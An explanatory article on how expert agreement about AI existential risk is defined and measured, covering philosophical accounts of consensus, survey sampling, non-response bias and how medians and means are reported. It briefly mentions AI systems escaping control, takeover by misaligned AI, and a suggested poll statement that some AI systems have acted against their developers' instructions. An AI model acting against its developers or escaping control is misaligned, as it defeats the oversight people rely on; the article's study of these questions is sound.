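# Expert agreement on AI risk and the influence of academic disciplines

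## What agreement among experts means and how it is measured

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on claims about what experts think, especially about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The figures seem to conflict. According to one headline, only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. According to another, experts see a 10% chance that AI will end or disempower humanity, and in a third, the chance is 25%.

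Researchers got these numbers by asking different people different questions. The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked them to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. The 10% and the 25% are estimates of probability. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about misinformation, perhaps because it is already happening, and someone who names extinction may think it very unlikely but so terrible that it worries them most. All the figures could therefore be accurate, and none of them alone shows whether experts agree.

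### Three things called consensus

Consensus is agreement by a large majority of relevant experts on a stated claim. Anyone who reports a consensus has to choose how large a majority to require and state that choice. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, as the philosopher Boaz Miller shows in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all 100 believe it is less than 1%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

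People use the word "consensus" for three different situations, and much confusion about AI surveys comes from mixing them up. In the simplest, many people give the same answer, but each may have their own reason for it and may have understood the question differently. The philosopher Steve Fuller calls this an accidental consensus. His standard example is a random group of survey respondents, because pollsters rarely check that everyone understood the question the same way, and they can change how much agreement they find by rewording it.

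A community can also treat a question as settled. Nearly all medical scientists accept that HIV causes AIDS; they teach it, build treatments on it and no longer argue with the few who deny it. On the account that Miller adopts, such a consensus is a joint commitment to let a claim stand as the group's position, and it does not require every member to believe the claim privately. Some eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat really was a fluid, "caloric", while others treated the fluid as a useful device. They could still work together, because all of them reasoned with it. (They were also all wrong, which is a reason not to equate a settled question with a true answer.)

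A policymaker usually wants agreement that is itself good evidence. To decide when agreement alone gives someone who cannot judge the research directly a reason to believe the experts, Miller asks what best explains the agreement. It may come from knowledge, but it may also come from luck, bias, or a decision to present a united front. He proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the most likely explanation.

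One of them, which he calls social calibration, is that the parties mean the same thing by their key terms and accept the same standards of evidence. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates endorsed a common document but, on one scholar's reading, kept quite different ideas of what "family planning" and "reproductive rights" meant. Agreement of that sort cannot be shared knowledge. The parties may still differ on deeper questions of interpretation. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics, and their consensus covers only that mathematics and its tested predictions.

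Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which requires that several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way and that the group not ignore or suppress evidence against its view. The consilience only has to be apparent because scientists have several methods for weighing mixed evidence, these methods can give different results, and there is no neutral method for deciding whether the evidence truly converges.

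The remaining condition is social diversity among those who agree. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analysis of smoke. Tobacco companies then turn out to have helped to fund all of the research. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. If the consensus included researchers without such ties, and non-smokers as well as smokers, it would be harder to attribute to something other than knowledge. Diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial.

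One objection to Miller's diversity condition is that science produced good theories for centuries while shutting out women and most of the world's population. Miller replies that some of the scientific agreements from that time deserved less trust than they got, and that diversity, like his other conditions, comes in degrees. When an agreement falls short of the conditions, it adds nothing to whatever evidence the experts already have, though the claim they agree on may still be true.

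These conditions explain why agreement across several disciplines should count for more than agreement within one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that she is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that each of two experts is three times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false. If they worked independently, their joint endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine, but if one merely repeats the other, it multiplies them by only three, the same as a single endorsement.

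Requiring experts to be strictly independent is too demanding, because scientists who share work and criticise one another often reach better conclusions than those who work alone. Miller thinks it matters more that people reach the same conclusion from different kinds of evidence, which different disciplines tend to supply. In lawsuits over toxic substances, for example, epidemiologists present studies of human populations and toxicologists present experiments on animals, so a flaw in one method need not affect the other.

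Disciplines are only a proxy, however. For about thirty years, doctors wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid, rather than bacteria, caused ulcers. The error persisted for several unrelated reasons: an eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies were selling antacids.

The same caution applies to AI. Suppose computer scientists, economists and historians of technology all came to expect a loss of human control. Their agreement would be impressive if each group had reached that view from its own material, but if they had all taken it from the same two or three books, it would add little to the arguments in those books. Calibration could also fail, since people in different fields may mean different things by "control" and so may not actually agree.

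### Four ways to measure agreement

Researchers can measure agreement by counting the positions that authors take in published papers. The best-known examples come from climate science. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. It rated 32.6% as endorsing the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% as rejecting it, 0.3% as expressing uncertainty and 66.4% as taking no position. The famous figure of 97% covers only the abstracts that took a position, of which 97.1% endorsed the view. When the team asked authors to rate their own full papers, the share taking no position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the view.

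Researchers disagree about how to count papers that take no position. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012, discarded 282 that were not relevant climate science, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. The consensus is 99.85% if papers that take no position count as agreement, and 99.53% if they are excluded. If only papers that explicitly or implicitly endorse the consensus count as agreement, the share of all 2,718 is about 31%, calculated from their counts. Their argument for counting papers that take no position as agreement, which seems right for climate change, is that geologists do not restate their belief in plate tectonics in every article, and that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to publish study after study of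 its effects without mentioning their doubts.

Counting papers would not be a good way to measure expert agreement on whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. The cause of global warming is already at work, thousands of scientists have measured it, and a sceptic could challenge their findings with data. Nobody has observed AI permanently disempowering humanity, and there is no established theory of whether it will that authors could be taking for granted. If a paper on image recognition doesn't mention extinction, readers can't infer what its authors expect. Researchers who do write about extinction have mostly chosen the subject because they think it is important or want to rebut people who do, so a count would partly measure who wanted to write about it. Literature counts could still work for narrower claims about existing systems, such as whether a certain kind of failure occurs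 in tests.

Polling avoids some of these problems. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that the exact statement of interest may not appear anywhere in the literature, and that papers from several years do not show what scientists think now. A poll can quickly find out what scientists currently think of that exact statement. But its results depend on who replies and how the statement is worded, and it directly measures only the simplest kind of consensus, many people giving the same answer. The philosopher of science James Ladyman raised a broader objection to polling when he told the online magazine Coda Story that scientists reach consensus through meetings and journals, in a structured community where not everyone has an equal say, and that an institution that wants to take a position normally appoints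 a committee to write a report.

In structured elicitation, the organisers recruit fewer people and ask more of each. They define the quantity to be judged and collect the experts' estimates and reasons. In a Delphi study, a common form, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. This suits forecasts, which no data can yet settle. However, experts who have read each other's answers are no longer independent, so the value of any convergence depends on whether they were persuaded by a good argument or moved because they noticed they were outliers.

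Experts can also write a statement together. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reaches agreement through repeated discussion, without voting, and uses a fixed vocabulary of likelihoods to record uncertainty where it cannot agree. He argued that AI policy had no comparable procedure, though he was writing before the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI. A joint statement comes closest to showing what a community will treat as settled, but it can hide disputes. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation despite major disagreements over safe doses. According to the historical work that Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

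### Polling the world's scientists on one sentence

The most ambitious recent attempt at polling began with a failed survey by Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University. In June 2022 he emailed scientists there to ask whether they agreed that colours exist only in the mind. He expected them to be nearly unanimous, but Coda Story reported that they argued about what a colour is, and the answers were almost worthless as data. Because many people had replied, he kept the format and looked for a plainer statement.

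A year later Vickers and colleagues ran the method in 30 institutions across 12 countries. A coordinator at each, usually a philosopher of science, sent local scientists a short personal email with a link to what the team called a ten-second survey, with one statement and five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A single-use code recorded the voter's institution and broad field, but no name. The test statement was that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. The team chose it because they expected nearly everyone to agree, which would show how a solid consensus looks when measured this way.

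The survey went to 20,085 scientists, and 6,807 answered, a response rate of 33.9%. The researchers list comparable surveys with response rates between 7% and 25%. Overall, 93.2% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed.

That may look low for such a claim. Ignorance does not seem to be the reason, since 93.5% of physicists agreed despite having no special knowledge of viruses. The team suggest, among other things, that some people tick "neutral" to avoid answering and that others believe on principle that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. Wording probably mattered too. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. When the team asked again there, in Spanish, whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes the disease, 142 of 143 respondents agreed, although only a quarter of those invited replied and they may not have been typical.

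Vickers and colleagues therefore advise against treating any percentage as meaningful by itself. They propose 93% as a baseline. A later statement with the same wording and method that scores about as high would count as having solid support, even if it falls short of the 97% familiar from climate science. Agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through the poll and fell after the reminder email, so people who replied late were less convinced than those who replied early. People who never reply may differ even more, which is a reason for some caution about all such polls.

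By late 2023 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists. It does not appear to have published a poll on any statement about AI. A suitable statement would make a single claim about existing evidence, for instance that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that some AI systems have acted against their developers' instructions. Forecasts fit the format badly. A scientist who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and one who puts it at zero would both disagree with "AI will cause human extinction". Scientists who agreed that "AI poses a serious risk of extinction" would have very different probabilities in mind. If the statement included a number, the poll would show only whether each scientist's estimate was above or below it.

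Similar polls on AI would also need to survey different people. The 2023 poll covered physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences. It did not cover computer science, and it excluded psychologists, social scientists and scientists in industry, where much of the leading work on AI takes place. Opinion on AI may also vary more across fields than opinion on the cause of a famous disease.

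### Which risk the experts are agreeing about

Any statement about expert agreement on AI risk has to specify the harm, because the term covers at least three families of harm. Misuse is the use of AI to hurt others, through fraud, cyberattacks or help with building weapons. Researchers in computer security, biosecurity and international relations study it. Accidents and loss of control involve systems that fail or pursue aims nobody intended, in the extreme case beyond anyone's power to stop them. Most research on this family comes from machine learning, safety engineering and philosophy. It includes work on alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend, or ought to intend. Social and economic harm includes lost jobs, discrimination, invasion of privacy and the concentration of power in a few firms. Economists, lawyers, sociologists and ethicists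 do much of the research on it. Existential risk can arise within more than one of these families, since either a weapon built with AI's help or a system that escaped control could lead to extinction.

Surveyors categorize risks differently, and their choices affect the headline results. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted free-text answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by "misuse" at 9.9%, which they defined as incorrect or inappropriate use and which therefore overlaps with accidents. Misinformation accounted for 8.8%, jobs for 7.1% and bias for 4.5%. "Alignment and control", at 4.0%, was separate from existential risk, at 3%. Coders could assign an answer to up to three categories, so these two groups may overlap, but the 3% may not include everyone whose main worry was losing control of AI.

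## Who is counted as an expert

Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who answers. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers who publish at leading AI venues put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, answering an adapted version of the same question before the event, gave a mean of 50.5% and a median in the 40% to 60% band.

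Some of the difference has other causes. The Harvard question added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", had people choose from ranges instead of giving any number, and was asked more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. But these changes are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the median. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are more likely than most to be worried about it already.

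### Whom the surveys reach

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which it selects whom to invite. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, builds its list from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, JMLR. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of authors who had published in these venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92% of them.

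Such a list is a good way to find active researchers, since everyone on it has recently passed peer review at a competitive venue, but a worse way to find staff of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that those companies publish less and less at the six venues, and that the team behind the December 2024 survey think the sample probably contains too few of the companies' researchers.

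O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They took 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories, identified 165,226 authors and wrote to a random sample of 99,516. This list includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The team chose arXiv partly because researchers outside universities use it too, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey was only in English, so it may have missed researchers who prefer another language.

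The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend, which was a much shorter list.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Date | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | October 2023 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% of working addresses |
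| AI Impacts | Authors at the same venues in 2023 | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |
| UCL | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020 to 2024 | June to July 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 5,318 finished (4,260 analysed) | 7.6% |
| Safety summit | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Not stated | 59 published | Not stated |

The response rates in the table are not all calculated the same way. For 2023, AI Impacts counted everyone who answered at least one question, and 95% of them reached the end. UCL's 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of the people on its list finished, and the analysis uses the answers of 4.3%, because the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its own methods, therefore gives UCL's response rate as 4%. Nearly a quarter of the answers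 AI Impacts received in December 2024 came from people it had invited by mistake, and it removed those answers.

The *FAQ* also says that UCL's choice of population was not transparent. That seems unfair, since O'Donovan and colleagues state the categories, the dates and the number of authors. A better criticism is that UCL does not appear to have tried to reduce or measure the difference between people who answered and people who did not. AI Impacts puts its own response rate in context by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% but also that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. A rate of 10% or 15% is therefore normal for a survey of this size, though the results can still be heavily biased.

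### A survey of people already concerned about existential risk

The summit's organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

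The question did not mention AI. Most attendees presumably had it in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Attendees also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but not necessarily bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even in a world without humans as they exist today. Even this small, like-minded group therefore did not meet Miller's first condition for treating a consensus as evidence, which is that people mean the same thing by the key terms.

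Attendees also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and 73% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more existential risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Of the 59, 43 wanted the community to put more resources into addressing the danger that people use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. This danger averaged +0.78 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of attendees who expected AGI after 2032. When attendees picked up to three sub-fields that most needed extra resources, advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Technical safety research ranked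 tenth of 14, chosen by 15%.

One critic called the exercise an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they already agreed with one cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by its central figures, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

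An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk had selected for such views, but thought the critic overestimated the effect of the memos. The organisers had recommended a few at the start, and after that attendees' votes decided which ones were prominent. Many attendees had already thought about the questions, and the organiser thought many had probably answered before reading any memos.

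This reply deals fairly well with the reading list, but selection matters more. People who conclude that AI poses little existential risk have little reason to make a career of preventing it, and those who worry mainly about AI's present harms are more likely to join AI ethics research, which grew up around fairness, accountability and harm to particular groups, and to stay away from a summit on extinction. So the 25% is good evidence of what one influential community believes, but poor evidence of what AI experts believe in general.

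The attendees may still be right, since some may have entered the field because they examined the arguments and found them convincing. Their views are also less unusual than the difference in medians suggests. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 26% of researchers gave AI at least a 25% chance of causing extinction or something comparable.

### What a low response rate leaves open

Even a perfect list of experts can give a misleading survey result if the people who answer have different views from those who do not. This is called non-response bias, and its possible size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

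Let r be the response rate and s the share of respondents who hold a certain view. Respondents who hold the view then make up rs of everyone on the list. The people who did not answer make up 1 − r, and the survey contains no information about what they think. If none of them holds the view, the true share is rs. If all of them do, it is rs + (1 − r). The true share must therefore satisfy:

rs ≤ true share ≤ rs + (1 − r)

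If 10% of the people contacted respond (r = 0.10) and half of the respondents hold a view (s = 0.50), the true share could be anywhere from 5%, if no nonrespondents hold it, to 95%, if they all do. The numbers were similar in December 2024, when about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted responded and 51% of the researchers in the analysis gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, that result is compatible with almost any level of concern among AI researchers.

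The bounds are always 1 − r apart, however many people answer. A survey with 4,000 answers and a response rate of 4% therefore leaves more room for this kind of error than one in which 40 out of 100 people reply, although the smaller survey's bounds would apply only to those 100 people. In the COVID-19 poll by Vickers and colleagues, 33.9% responded and 93.2% of them agreed, so the formula gives bounds of 32% and 98%.

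The extremes are not believable. The true share could be 5% only if every researcher who ignored the email rejected the view that half of the respondents hold. It is more useful to ask how the share changes if people with that view are more likely to respond. If they are twice as likely as others to respond, 50% of respondents corresponds to 33% of everyone on the list, and if they are three times as likely, it corresponds to 25%. A factor of three is hard to believe when the invitation mentions only progress in AI, but a smaller factor is plausible and could still mean that a view held by most respondents is held by a minority of everyone on the list.

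### How AI Impacts looked for bias

AI Impacts tried to keep opinions about risk from affecting who took part in its survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the team offered payment to 1,003 people and none to another 1,003, compared the response rates, and decided to pay every participant $50.

The team also checked whether people left when they saw the questions. Of those who started the survey, 95% reached the end, and an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. This rules out a serious bias from people who dropped out. Even if the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the extinction question had all been the least worried people, the median would still have been 5%. The 85% who never answered anything could still have biased the result, because a group that large could move the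 median almost anywhere.

The team looked up the available demographic details of many of those people. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%, and people who did their first degree in Asia at 84%. In the published paper on the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

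Where response rates differed, the effect on the results was probably small. Women made up only about a tenth of the list. Highly cited authors had similar views to participants overall, with 59.0% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, compared with 57.8% of all participants. The figure was lower, at 48.0%, among people with at least 20 years in their field. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others, so a higher response rate among them would have raised the overall estimate.

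These comparisons show that the survey did not miss whole groups of researchers with very different views, but people's opinions may still affect who answers within each group. For example, half of the men and half of the women surveyed might be worried about AI. If 20% of the worried people reply and 10% of the others do, men and women both have a response rate of 15%. Comparing the sexes would then reveal no problem, even though two-thirds of the replies come from worried people.

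AI Impacts has better evidence on this point. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to answer a survey out of alarm about it, so alarmed respondents probably don't explain the 5% median.

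This test does not cover people who declined the survey because they disliked it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, but AI Impacts considers that unlikely.

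Even if the 10% figure is right, the effect would be modest. Suppose that half of the respondents hold a view, that everyone who refused because of their opinions rejects it, and that the remaining non-respondents think as the respondents do. At the 2023 response rate, the share holding the view would fall from 50% to about 46%. The assumption about the remaining non-respondents is weak, because they make up about three-quarters of the list and nobody has measured their opinions.

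Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think AI will achieve little, or do mostly harm, may never become AI researchers. Even a high response rate would not correct for this, because they would not be in the group surveyed.

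Together, the tests suggest that the 2023 survey roughly represents authors at the six venues. They support the December 2024 survey less directly, because the response rate had fallen from 15% to 10% by then.

### A small poll and a set of interviews

The online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, participants needed to have published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted, so the bar was lower than in the AI Impacts surveys. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named structural effects such as economic disruption and concentrated power. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, and more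 than half wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

With 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on a figure near 50%, so the ten-point gap between malicious use and structural effects, with malicious use ahead, could easily be chance. The poll is weak evidence that concern is common among people who write AI papers, and it cannot be used to rank their concerns.

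In September 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania, the makers say their sample is not representative, because they approached people through their own contacts, the people who agreed were mainly those with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. They had filmed another 10 interviews that they had not yet released.

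The interviews are useful because they record in detail how some people inside these companies think, and the AI Impacts surveys probably reach too few of those people. However, the interviews should not be turned into a percentage.

### Builders, risk researchers and forecasters

When experts agree, an outsider can usually trust them without worrying much about which ones to ask. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so it matters who has the relevant expertise. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from these figures that the field cannot agree on anything.

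Critics have doubted whether the thousands of authors surveyed by AI Impacts are experts on AI risk. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, one participant replied that the survey was designed to reach machine-learning researchers and never presented them as having special knowledge of risk. That is a fair defence of the survey, but it does not justify a headline that calls the respondents experts on extinction.

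The case for asking people who build AI systems is that they know the technology at first hand. Grace and colleagues think this puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, but add that experts in AI research may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of non-technical factors. Research in the sociology of technology suggests that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed, perhaps because they see the failed experiments and fragile results. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL value closeness because of this uncertainty, and therefore object to asking such people for probabilities as though they had privileged knowledge of the future.

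In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team say that researchers' views matter because researchers are close to the technology and help steer it. This is a good argument for surveying them even if they predict badly, since their worries may affect what they build, but it is no reason to treat their estimates of extinction risk as accurate. O'Donovan and colleagues also advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a financial or political stake in it, and many of the people who build AI have such a stake.

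A person can build AI systems for years without considering how those systems might cause a catastrophe, whereas researchers who study the risks have spent that time on the arguments, the objections and the evidence from tests. These researchers may also have knowledge from outside computer science. For example, whether AI helps someone to release a dangerous pathogen depends on laboratory skills and controls over materials as well as on the model. Some surveys have therefore looked well beyond AI developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international AI experts on 24 kinds of risk, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts about weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks.

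The drawback, which also affected the summit, is that people who study a danger and decide it is slight tend to move on, so those who remain may agree partly because the others have left. A survey could correct for this by including people who have stopped working on AI risk, but they would be hard to list.

Trained forecasters have a different claim to expertise. Judging whether AI will disempower humanity requires prediction, and knowing a subject does not make someone good at predicting its future. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, have practised turning arguments into probabilities and have had their predictions scored for accuracy. Most also have careers that do not depend on AI being powerful or dangerous.

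Superforecasters' distance from the field does not always make them more cautious than experts about what AI will achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, compares forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

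But forecasters build a good record on questions that have been settled, usually within a few years, and nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction. Such a forecast also depends on how society would respond to AI. On the catastrophic risk panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as 10% of the world's population, because some expected earlier warning events to prompt protective rules. An AI researcher has no obvious advantage over a historian of industrial accidents in judging that.

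## What the surveys ask and how the answers are summarised

The choice of experts explains only part of the difference between the headline figures. Researchers have also asked experts different questions: how likely a catastrophe is, which danger worries them most, or what they predict a panel of experts will one day say. Researchers then reduce thousands of answers to one or two figures, and their method can also change the headline figure.

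### Asking for a probability

In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. People who got the general version stated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The time-limited version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. About half of the respondents got the general version, and about a quarter got each of the others.

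Nearly everyone had already answered a broader question about high-level machine intelligence, which the team defines as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed it would exist one day and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
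|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: time-limited version | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Fewer people gave at least 10% on the time-limited version, which makes sense because a disaster has less time to happen. It is odder that slightly more people gave at least 10% to extinction from loss of control than to extinction from AI in general, since the first is only one form of the second and cannot be more likely. With groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points could be chance. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to picture, and so make it feel more likely.

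The five-outcome question shows a clearer effect. Its respondents assumed that very powerful AI would exist, and "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment. Both should have raised the answers, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version. One plausible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to "extremely bad" meant giving less to another outcome. The general version asked only about extinction or disempowerment.

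Headlines often shorten the event to "extinction". AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

The questions also leave respondents to make their own assumptions about what governments will do. Someone might give extinction a 1% chance because they think AI is harmless, or because they expect strict laws to prevent a disaster. A commenter on Hanania's article made this point and warned against using low forecasts to argue that regulation is unnecessary. Surveyors can avoid this by telling respondents what to assume. For example, the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged the risks in a "business-as-usual" scenario, and gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a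 catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, their threshold for catastrophe was far below extinction, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

### Median, mean and spread

Suppose ten researchers give these percentages for the chance of extinction:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5% here, so the median is 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, 163 ÷ 10, or 16.3%. The answers are invented, but their median and mean are close to the 5% and 16.2% from the general version in 2023.

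The mean is so much higher than the median because nobody can answer below zero, while a few people can answer far above 5%. The two highest answers account for 120 of the 163 points. If the person who said 80 had said 100, the mean would rise to 18.3%, and if that person had not replied, it would fall to 9.2%. Either way, the median would still be 5%.

The median describes the group better. A median of 5% means at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, and at least half put it at 5% or less.

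The mean is more useful to someone who has to act and cannot tell which expert is right. If that person picked one of the ten researchers at random and trusted them completely, the overall chance of extinction would be 16.3%, because each answer, including the 80%, would have a one-in-ten chance of being picked. This assumes that every respondent is equally likely to be right, including anyone who answered carelessly. Differences among very small probabilities also have almost no effect on the mean, as would be the case if the two zeros were replaced with one in a million.

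To see whether the experts agree, a reader needs the spread of their answers, such as the range covered by the middle half. The median and mean are not enough, because in the invented example the median would be the same if all ten experts had said 5%, and the mean would be the same if all ten had said 16.3%. The middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 20% in that example and, according to the figures Hanania quotes, ran from 1% to 25% in the December 2024 survey.

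Another way to measure consensus is to count how many people accept a particular claim. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, a majority but not a large one. Agreement was greater about what to do, as 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. Hanania's conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything therefore fits the probability estimates better than it fits the survey as a whole.

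### Whether estimates rose in 2024

According to Portfolio, the median for the general version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. These figures are comparable because the question Portfolio describes matches the 2023 wording, and AI Impacts says it keeps its questions almost identical from year to year. The 1,489 answers cited in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* cover all three versions, so that total is not comparable with the 1,321 people who answered the general version alone in 2023.

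But while the median doubled, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The ten invented answers show how this can happen. If the two people who said 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen one percentage point, to 17.3%.

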